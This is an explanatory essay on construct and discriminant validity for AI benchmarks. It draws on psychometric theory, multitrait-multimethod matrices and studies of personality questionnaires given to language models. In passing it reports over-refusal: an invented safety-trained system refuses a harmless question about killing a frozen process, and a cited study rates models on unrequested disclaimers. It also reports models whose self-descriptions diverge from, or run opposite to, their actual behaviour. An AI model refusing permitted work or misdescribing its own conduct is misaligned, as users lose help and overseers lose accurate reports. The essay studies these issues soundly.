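# Construct and Discriminant Validity of AI Benchmark Scores

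## What a benchmark score claims, and the evidence that can support it

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns credit when its final answer matches the stored one. Researchers are interested in the score mainly as a sign of a broader ability to reason through several steps, and that interpretation needs evidence. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and AI researchers have taken most of their vocabulary for it from psychology.

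A *construct* is an attribute that test makers want to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, anxiety or harmfulness. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of the idea. On this definition, validity is a property of an interpretation of the score, not of the test, so the same score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for a more ambitious one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is much stronger evidence that the system can do textbook linear algebra than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

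### An invented benchmark

Suppose a company publishes a benchmark of "harm avoidance" with 400 requests, some dangerous and some innocent. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) marks each reply. The company runs 20 models and reports that their scores correlate at 0.85 with scores on HELM Safety, a standardised suite of five safety benchmarks that Stanford introduced in November 2024. It also reports that the baseline models, which nobody modified for the test, average 61 out of 100, while a system it engineered for safety scores 93. The company concludes that its benchmark has "convergent and discriminant validity".

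Take the 0.85 first. It is a *rank correlation*, Spearman's rho, which runs from -1 to +1 and measures how far two benchmarks put the same models in the same order. With n models and no ties, and with d for the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If two benchmarks rank five models identically except that first and second place are swapped, Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Rho ignores the size of score differences, so a one-point lead counts the same as a forty-point lead. It is also imprecise with only 20 models. By the usual approximation, a rho of 0.85 then has a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.94.

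The company offers the correlation as evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that different measures of the same construct agree. The correlation is such evidence only if HELM Safety itself measures harm avoidance. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the established measure may be no better than the new test. In their example, a researcher checks a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist called one easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Agreement among several such measures shows that they share some common factor, but doesn't establish what that factor is. In the company's case, it could be harm avoidance, a habit of refusing, or the general improvement in newer and larger models.

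Disagreement would be just as hard to interpret, since a low correlation might come from a flaw in either benchmark or in the idea behind both. A new measure can also be more accurate than the old one. People first checked thermometers against how hot things felt, but now they trust the thermometer over touch. A benchmark that improved on HELM Safety should produce some different results, and its developer would then need other evidence to show which results were right.

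### Separating systems and separating constructs

The company's second result is *known-groups evidence*, which shows that a score differs between groups already known to differ on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl listed it in 1955 as "group differences." Their example was a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave had checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Attendance is not the same as attitude, so the difference could not establish what the scale measured, but finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Known-groups evidence typically has this asymmetry, in that the absence of an expected difference weakens a validity claim more than its presence supports one.

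The groups in such a comparison should overlap somewhat, so a gap with no overlap is also a reason for doubt. Cronbach and Meehl thought that an intelligence-test item correlating at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect". A gap like this on the harm-avoidance benchmark might come from a stock refusal phrase that the engineered system always uses and the others never do. The comparison also includes only one engineered system.

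Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a distinction about coaching from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen that applies well to engineered systems. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork and the test score rises too, the rise is evidence that the test is valid. A test has poor validity if its scores rise when coaching improves only test-taking. The company's safety training may have changed how its system behaves everywhere, or it may have only taught the system a style of reply that the judge rates highly. The 32-point gap is consistent with both explanations, and only a measurement from outside the benchmark could distinguish them.

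*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of *other constructs*. None of the evidence above is of this kind, even if the announcement describes it that way. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the term and argued that anyone who proposes a new construct is distinguishing it from constructs already in use, and must check that the distinction holds. A new test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else, just as it can fail because it correlates too weakly with a test of the same thing. Researchers can check for both problems at once with Campbell and Fiske's matrix, a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods.

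Known-groups and discriminant comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve telling things apart. A known-groups comparison needs one measure and two groups of systems, while a discriminant comparison needs at least two measures, of different constructs, taken on the same systems. A gap between baseline and engineered systems, however wide, is therefore not discriminant evidence. To get that evidence, the company would have to run its 20 models on, for example, a test of general capability and a test of over-refusal (the tendency to turn down innocent requests), and show that harm avoidance correlates clearly less with these than with HELM Safety.

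A benchmark can pass either check and fail the other. Suppose the judge gives high marks to every refusal, and the company's safe system refuses nearly everything, including a question about how to kill a frozen process on a laptop. The gap is enormous, but the scores also correlate at 0.9 with the over-refusal test, so the benchmark has failed to distinguish avoiding harm from refusing too much.

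A different version of the benchmark might consist entirely of requests about chemical weapons, and its scores might hardly correlate with capability or over-refusal. If the company trained its safe system only against harassment, that system may score no better than the baseline models. The benchmark would then pass the discriminant check but fail the known-groups check, and the choice of group may well be the reason. A random number generator would also pass every discriminant check, because its output correlates with nothing. Low correlations therefore count in a benchmark's favour only once its developer has shown that the score is consistent and agrees with something it should agree with.

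### Noise in the scores

*Reliability* is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the measurement, for instance with freshly sampled answers or on the other half of the questions. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum. They define reliability as agreement between two efforts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between efforts that use methods as different as possible. Comparing two runs of the harm-avoidance benchmark with the same judge falls at the reliability end. Comparing the benchmark with a second one that uses similar prompts and the same judge falls close to that end.

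Unreliability weakens correlations, and by a known amount. Treat each observed score as a true score plus random error, and let the reliability r_xx be the share of the variance in measure x that comes from true scores. If the errors in x and y are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of the two measures but do inflate the variance of each. The observed correlation r_xy is therefore the correlation between true scores multiplied by √(r_xx r_yy), and dividing undoes the damage:

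corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx r_yy).

With an observed correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.60 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.80. The underlying correlation is therefore fairly strong, but noise in the measurements made it look moderate.

By the same arithmetic, two benchmarks with those reliabilities would correlate at only about 0.75, on average, even if they measured the same thing. If the company's 0.85 had come from such a pair, the corrected value would be 1.14, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The likely explanations would be luck in a small sample, reliability estimates that were too low, or errors shared by the two benchmarks. The formula is also meant for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, so applying it to ranks is an approximation.

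Noise lowers the correlation between two tests, which weakens convergent evidence but makes discriminant evidence look stronger. Developers have less reason to notice the second effect. Suppose a company reports a correlation of 0.45 between its harm-avoidance benchmark and a general capability test as evidence that they measure different constructs. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.5 and the capability test 0.9, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.67, and the constructs look less distinct. This correction deals only with random error. If a judge favours long, apologetic refusals on every run, its bias counts as reliable variance and the correction doesn't remove it. Psychologists call agreement that comes from a shared format or scorer, rather than a shared construct, a *method effect*.

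Correlations can also put rough bounds on how much of a score reflects its construct. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a supposed test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which would then be between 36% and 84%. Even this wide range is more useful than a verdict of "valid", and Cronbach and Meehl thought the real task was to state the degree of validity.

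### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what this evidence shows. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations among constructs and observable behaviour. Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with sweating palms after a student hears that he has failed an exam, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores fall in a sensible order across four diagnosed groups, from anxious patients to psychopathic ones. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival theory that the test measures academic ambition. The example combines convergent, discriminant and known-groups evidence in a single argument.

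A company that accepted this account would write down, before testing, what harm avoidance should correlate with and what it should be independent of, and would have to publish that list. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Harm avoidance has the same problem, since one developer may count a flat refusal to discuss drug doses as caution while another counts it as a harm.

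The second account comes from Samuel Messick in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), validity on this account depends on whether the evidence and assumptions warrant a stated interpretation and use of the scores. It doesn't require settling whether the construct exists. The company would have to say how it wants people to use the score, perhaps to choose a model for a school, and then defend each step from 400 judged replies to that decision, taking into account the consequences of a wrong choice. Critics find this account too broad, because if ethics and policy bear on validity, it becomes hard to say where validity is established.

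Salaudeen and colleagues have turned a related approach into a procedure for AI evaluation. The evaluator first asks whether the claim is about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on linear algebra questions), or a construct. Every claim needs evidence that the questions cover the relevant content and that the result carries over to the settings the claim is about. If the claim is about a different criterion from the one measured, the evaluator must also show that the measured criterion predicts it. If the claim is about a construct, the evaluator also needs convergent and discriminant evidence, and evidence that the parts of the test relate to each other as theory predicts. The evaluator must also examine the consequences of using the score.

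They try this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The evidence in the original GPQA paper gives decent support to claims about how well a model answers such questions. It gives much weaker support to claims about general reasoning, because the paper did not correlate the scores with other tests of reasoning or separate reasoning from subject knowledge and memorisation. Similarly, the company's benchmark might support the claim that a model handles these kinds of request well, but the claim that the model avoids harm would need much more evidence.

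*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the simplest and most demanding account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations are at best indirect evidence of this. To meet this standard, the company would have to find something in its models that amounts to harm avoidance, change it, and show that the score changes as a result. The engineered system is a crude attempt at such an intervention, which may be why known-groups results seem so persuasive. But the company intervened on its training recipe, and it is still an open question whether the recipe changed harm avoidance or something else.

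Freiesleben argues that the first account is the best foundation for current research on what language models can do. He thinks Borsboom's realism is too demanding, because interpretability research, which looks inside models for the mechanisms behind their behaviour, has mostly found narrow ones, such as those for addition, and nothing yet that corresponds to reasoning in general. He thinks Messick and Kane require too little theory, because their approach offers little help in working out what a contested construct means. He would instead specify the network first, build benchmarks for the narrow tasks within it, and then check whether scores across many models show the expected pattern. For reasoning, he takes the network from a well-supported theory of human cognitive abilities, so reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

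Borsboom has argued that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben grants that coherence with a network doesn't prove a causal link, but answers that real causes would produce such correlations, so a benchmark that lacks them has a validity problem on either view. He also sees a practical advantage over psychology, because running the same models on dozens of benchmarks is easier than getting the same people to sit dozens of tests. Resolving a conflict between the scores and the network is harder, he concedes, because nothing in the data shows which to revise. His case is strongest for reasoning, where psychologists have spent decades developing the network. A developer who wants to measure harm avoidance has no comparably developed network and would have to build most of it from scratch.

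### How often developers look for evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest survey of benchmarking practice, *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers then used a questionnaire to record what each paper's benchmark was for, how it worked and what its developers concluded.

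Of the 445 papers, 53.4% gave some evidence for construct validity, but the standard was low, and a paper could meet it by arguing that its tasks resembled real work. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks of similar phenomena, the first step towards convergent evidence, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The review also reports that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the detailed coding shows that most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. The review gives no figure for discriminant evidence because the published questionnaire has no item on comparisons with benchmarks of *different* phenomena.

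These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and everything since 2024.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, coding which risks each one covers, how it quantifies them, and how its measurements connect to harm in the world. Only 79 (38%) explicitly ground their definitions or proxies for harm in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. In the rest, "harm" means more or less what the developer took it to mean, which leaves little to build a nomological network from. Most of the benchmarks (166, or 79%) rely mainly or wholly on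 the proportion of answers that pass or fail, so a rude joke and a working recipe for nerve gas can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

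## Campbell and Fiske's matrix, and its use on personality tests for language models

Two tests can agree because they work in the same way. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this unreasonably high and blamed a "halo" effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects every separate rating. Similarly, in a 1937 study that used an activity wheel to measure rats' drives, hunger correlated with thirst at 0.87, about as highly as either measure correlated with itself on a retest. The scores probably depended more on how much each rat tended to run in a wheel than on the drive the experimenter meant to measure.

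Campbell and Fiske collected cases like these and argued from them that every test is a "trait-method unit". *Trait* is their word for a construct, and the method is everything about the test that a researcher could reuse to measure some other trait, such as the question format, the rating scale or the person doing the scoring. Both affect the score. If two tests of honesty rely on ratings by the same classmates, their scores might agree because both tests measure honesty or because the same people did the rating, and a researcher can't tell which from that correlation alone. To distinguish a method effect from a real similarity between traits, a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods.

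### The matrix and its four criteria

A multitrait-multimethod matrix with t traits and m methods has tm measures, and the correlations between them fall into three groups:

- same trait, different methods: t × m(m − 1)/2 correlations
- different traits, same method: m × t(t − 1)/2 correlations
- different traits, different methods: t(t − 1) × m(m − 1)/2 correlations

The diagonal, where each measure meets itself, holds the reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske then apply four criteria.

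Campbell and Fiske's first criterion is that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly above zero, and strongly enough to justify further study. This correlation is the convergent evidence, and many validation studies don't test the other criteria.

Second, each of these same-trait correlations should be higher than either measure's correlations with measures that share neither its trait nor its method. Published tests often failed even this basic requirement. The classic case is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but the sense-of-humour subtest correlated at 0.40 with a vocabulary subtest from a test of mental alertness.

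The third criterion, which is much harder to meet, is that a same-trait correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Burwen and Campbell (1957) used interviews and a checklist to measure people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitude to father correlated at 0.40 across the two methods, but within the interviews, attitude to father correlated with attitude to boss at 0.64. Someone who saw only the interviews might have concluded that people have a general attitude to authority. Across methods, attitudes to father and boss correlated at just 0.19 and 0.08, and the two measures of attitude to boss were not even positively correlated (−0.10).

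Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations throughout the matrix. If trait A correlates more strongly with B than with C under one method, it should also do so under the other method and across methods. The last three criteria provide the evidence of discriminant validity.

None of the four criteria sets a fixed cut-off. The best personality data that Campbell and Fiske could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. On the four best-supported traits, self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at only 0.31 to 0.46. These results still counted as good because almost every correlation with a different trait was lower. By the same logic, a same-trait correlation of 0.80 is poor evidence if different traits correlate at 0.85. Campbell and Fiske saw no need yet for a statistic summarizing a whole matrix.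 They wanted researchers to read the matrix for clues about which test to repair.

Campbell and Fiske accept convergence between two clearly different methods as sufficient, but discriminant validation can never be finished, because a matrix can show only that a measure differs from the other traits included in it. It is easy to show that a measure of social poise differs from a measure of interest in art, but it should also differ from a measure of leadership. A narrow range of scores can also distort the comparisons. If nearly every model scores 98% on a knowledge test, that test will correlate weakly with everything, and a refusal benchmark will look distinct from knowledge whether or not it is.

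### An invented matrix for a safety benchmark

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark author tests 60 models on three traits: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, and factual knowledge. The author measures each trait in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the best of four replies. In the judged version, the model writes a reply and an LLM judge scores it. The six measures give 15 correlations: 3 between measures of the same trait by different methods (in bold), 6 between different traits by the same method, and 6 between different traits by different methods. Reliabilities are in brackets.

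| | Refusing, choice | Answering, choice | Knowledge, choice | Refusing, judged | Answering, judged | Knowledge, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, choice | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Answering, choice | 0.62 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Knowledge, choice | 0.66 | 0.70 | (0.94) | | | |
| Refusing, judged | **0.55** | 0.28 | 0.33 | (0.86) | | |
| Answering, judged | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.58 | (0.85) | |
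| Knowledge, judged | 0.35 | 0.38 | **0.60** | 0.61 | 0.64 | (0.88) |

The same-trait correlations run from 0.50 to 0.60, so the benchmark passes the first criterion. It also passes the second, since the highest correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method is 0.40. It passes the fourth because, in every part of the matrix, refusing and answering are the least correlated pair and answering and knowledge are the most correlated.

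The third criterion fails for every trait, because each same-trait correlation is lower than all four of the same-method correlations that involve that trait. Multiple-choice refusal scores correlate more strongly with multiple-choice knowledge scores (0.66) than with refusal scores from replies the models write themselves (0.55). Noise doesn't explain this difference, which remains after correction for unreliability (about 0.71 and 0.62).

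The author can fairly say that the two refusal tests share something that the knowledge tests mostly lack. But a ranking of models on either version alone would partly reflect how well they handle that format, so the author should not publish it as a ranking on refusal. The author also should not quote the 0.55 alone as convergent evidence, because it looks respectable without the rest of the table. The author should next find out what each method adds to the scores. Some models may be bad at choosing between lettered options, or the judge may reward fluent prose regardless of content. A third method would help, such as having people read records of the models at work.

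The correlations of 0.28 to 0.40 are also hard to interpret, because better models may do better at everything, or the two formats may have something in common. Campbell and Fiske suggest including at least two traits that the researcher expects to be unrelated. If these still correlate across methods, the methods probably overlap.

### What later statistical models added

With 60 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.66 might be luck. The original criteria offer no formal test for this. They also leave the scores uncorrected for random error. From the 1970s, statisticians tried to solve both problems by modelling each score as a sum:

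score = λ × trait + γ × method + error.

If every variable has a variance of 1, and traits, methods and errors are unrelated to one another, λ² is the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and γ² the share that comes from the method. Fitting the model gives a more precise diagnosis than the criteria do, and we can roughly estimate these shares by hand from the invented matrix. Refusal scores correlate at 0.55 across methods, so the trait accounts for about 55% of their variance. Refusing and knowledge correlate at about 0.34 across methods but at 0.66 within multiple choice, and the difference, 0.32, is the share due to the multiple-choice format. The judged format's share is 0.27. So the refusal tests measure refusing more than they measure format. They fail the third criterion because the format effect adds to a real correlation between the traits, and the total for multiple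 choice, 0.34 + 0.32, is more than 0.55.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the full model often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, sometimes even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions, such as those that assume the methods are uncorrelated, are more stable, but they restrict what a method effect can look like, and experts disagree about which to use. As a compromise, Marsh and colleagues propose using several indicators to estimate each trait-method combination free of measurement error, then applying the original criteria to the resulting correlations with a significance test for each comparison. They also check that the average correlation between traits is similar for every method, since a large difference suggests that at least one method has a strong effect of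 its own.

Their demonstration uses 18,047 students. If each AI model counts as one test-taker, there are a few dozen at most, and many of those are closely related. Benchmark data may therefore support little more than the original comparisons, reported with uncertainty intervals.

### Personality questionnaires for language models

One way to get a larger sample is to have a single model answer questions in the role of many different people. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, using two questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items and the Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44. Each item is a statement, such as "I am the life of the party", that the respondent rates on a five-point scale. The researchers gave both questionnaires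 to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Later versions of the 2023 paper include newer models such as GPT-4o.

For each item, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible ratings as continuations of the prompt, and took the most likely rating as its response instead of having the model write an answer. They presented every item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. To vary the responses, they combined 50 short self-descriptions, including one that mentions mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter, with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model, so each model has its own matrix.

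Serapio-García and colleagues set fixed thresholds, unlike Campbell and Fiske. A model showed convergent validity if its scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.60 or more on average. It showed discriminant validity if these correlations exceeded those between different traits on the two questionnaires by at least 0.40 on average. These are some of the averages in their detailed results:

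| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (not instruction-tuned) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
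| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

By these figures, seven models pass the 0.40 rule, with Mixtral at exactly 0.40. The paper's summary table lists Llama 2-Chat 70B at 0.39 and GPT-4o mini at 0.38, which would leave only five. None of the six models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) came close. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the discriminant check matters. Its two extraversion scores may agree very well, but its scores for traits that should be different also agree to a large extent.

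The 0.40 rule is a stricter version of the second criterion, applied to averages. It omits the third, which would compare the same-trait correlations with those between different traits within one questionnaire. The methods are also very similar. The two questionnaires come from different research traditions and differ in length, but both ask a model to rate statements about itself on a five-point scale, and the researchers scored both from the same kind of probabilities. The highest same-trait correlations here, at 0.90, are about twice the best agreement between people's self-ratings and their teammates' ratings in the 1959 data. The similarity of the methods probably explains some of that difference.

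Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to change the models' traits through prompts. They built the prompts from 104 adjectives at nine levels of intensity, such as "a bit introverted" or "extremely" talkative, and checked whether IPIP-NEO scores changed to match. For eleven of the twelve models, the intended level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied much more. On the five-point scale, the average gap between scores under the lowest and highest prompts was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Scores on untargeted traits stayed fairly stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted somewhat. Control weakened when the prompts set all five traits at once. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness then moved only from 2.88 to 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only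 target.

This is known-groups evidence, and an early use of engineered systems to validate a test for language models. Researchers now also build *model organisms*, systems made to show one known behaviour. The design is weak because the prompts and the questionnaire share a vocabulary, since the researchers matched their adjectives to the IPIP-NEO's subscales. A model that has just read that it is talkative and energetic can rate itself highly on sociable statements by matching meanings, however it would behave in a conversation. The change in scores therefore mainly shows that the model can apply a description consistently.

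The researchers had checked questionnaires against other questionnaires, so they added a test on writing. Four of the larger models wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 shaping prompts, and separate software estimated personality from the text. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Shaping prompts seem to affect other tasks as well. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding such prompts changes models' benchmark results.

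The writing test is much better evidence than a second questionnaire. But each prompt told the model what personality to show in both tasks, so the 0.67 could come entirely from the model following the prompt twice. It doesn't show that a questionnaire could predict how a model writes when nobody has assigned it a personality. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), makes the fairly narrow claim that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". In the announcement from St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García said more broadly that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world.

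### Tests without assigned personalities

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, asked whether questionnaires can predict differences between models as people normally use them. They gave 13 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. They treated each model as a single individual, objecting that results from simulated respondents may depend on which personas the researcher picks. They compared each test with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities, and the researchers checked whether white users got better-off areas than Black users. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

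The answers were only moderately reliable. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many responses, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. The correlations between tests looked better. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, as theory predicts and as studies of people have found.

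Jung and colleagues count the correlation between the sexism and racism questionnaires as convergent validity. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, though, it is a correlation between different traits measured by the same method, like the interview correlation between attitudes to fathers and bosses. A model that strongly tends to give the socially approved answer would score low on both questionnaires, and this tendency alone could produce the correlation.

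The comparison with behaviour supports that suspicion. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with the matching tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were moderately to strongly negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worst on the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The comparison left out one model that could not follow the task instructions. With only 12 models remaining, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study also used only one task per construct. It is therefore better evidence that the questionnaires fail to predict behaviour on these tasks than that they reliably predict the opposite.

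These tests may have this problem because they borrow human concepts. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, checked this by writing 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for or refusing harmless requests. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five stable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks, with reliabilities of at least 0.93.

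For comparison, the models wrote 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary prompts. Three LLM judges rated the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the LLM judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

The human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other factor, but their correlation with self-reported guardedness was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on self-reported guardedness, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but its interval still included zero.

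Contreras also compared his questionnaire's rating scales with its scenario items, which described a situation and offered four courses of action. This comparison fits directly into a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For the same intended dimension, the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The questionnaire therefore fails the first criterion even without a comparison to behaviour. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for such a result: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait isn't a single thing. We can't tell from these data which is right.

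Twenty prompts may be too few to bring out each behaviour, and the study's 25 models, some from the same developer, are a small sample. Even so, the low average is hard to dismiss as noise, because the human ratings were reliable enough for correlations of 0.55 or more to show up if they existed.

### Why two questionnaires can agree and still not predict behaviour

Campbell and Fiske were mainly concerned with method effects that spread across traits. For example, a model that agrees with every statement will have inflated correlations between different traits as well as between two measures of the same trait, and the second and third criteria can expose this. But a method effect can also be specific to one trait. Training may give a model one consistent way of describing its caution and another of describing its talkativeness, with neither closely tied to its behavior.

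In symbols, let T be a model's actual behaviour on some trait and S its habitual self-description on that trait, apart from anything its behaviour would explain. Give both a variance of 1 and assume that they are unrelated. Two questionnaires each produce a score of

aT + sS + error,

and a behavioural test produces cT + error, also with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the two questionnaires correlate at a² + s², while either questionnaire correlates with the behavioural test at a × c. Take a = 0.1, s² = 0.85 and c = 0.8. The questionnaires then agree at 0.86 but correlate with behaviour at only 0.08. If self-descriptions on different traits are unrelated, the correlations between different traits are all close to zero and the matrix looks almost perfect. It can't separate T from S, because both questionnaires contain both. Only a measure without S can do that.

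This also helps to explain why Serapio-García and colleagues found 0.67 and Contreras found 0.09. In the first study, the differences came from prompts that shaped both how a model described itself and how it wrote, so T and S moved together. The second study compared different models with no assigned personality, so no prompt pushed T and S to match. A questionnaire could therefore be a decent check on whether a persona prompt has worked and still be nearly useless for choosing the more cautious of two models.

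A behavioural test solves the problem only if its scoring is independent too. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, and the correlation with the judges remained after controlling for length and formatting. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and that was without correcting for the number of comparisons. If the difference is real, a developer who checked this questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked, despite its weak correlation with people's ratings.

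## Correlating a new safety benchmark with HELM

A full multitrait-multimethod matrix needs several constructs, several methods and many model runs. Developers of safety benchmarks often use a simpler check instead, correlating their benchmark's scores with those of one established suite. A common choice is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

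### What "HELM's harm evaluation" refers to

"Correlating with HELM" is ambiguous because HELM has measured harm in several ways. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. It measured biased and toxic language in ordinary tasks such as summarisation, and added separate tests of four harms. The copying test gave a model the opening of a passage from a book, or of a function from the Linux source code, and measured how much of the rest the model reproduced. The disinformation test asked for headlines supporting a given claim (such as that COVID-19 is man-made) and for posts that would divide religious or racial groups. The bias test used BBQ, which consists of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The toxicity test had models continue sentences and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic classifier.

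The 2022 HELM results would be a poor standard against which to compare a new safety benchmark. Bias and toxicity in the ordinary tasks were low and similar across models, so those scores cannot rank them. BBQ did separate the models, but the three most accurate were also the only three whose biases matched those in society when a question lacked the context needed to answer it. A correlation with BBQ therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the accuracy score or the bias score.

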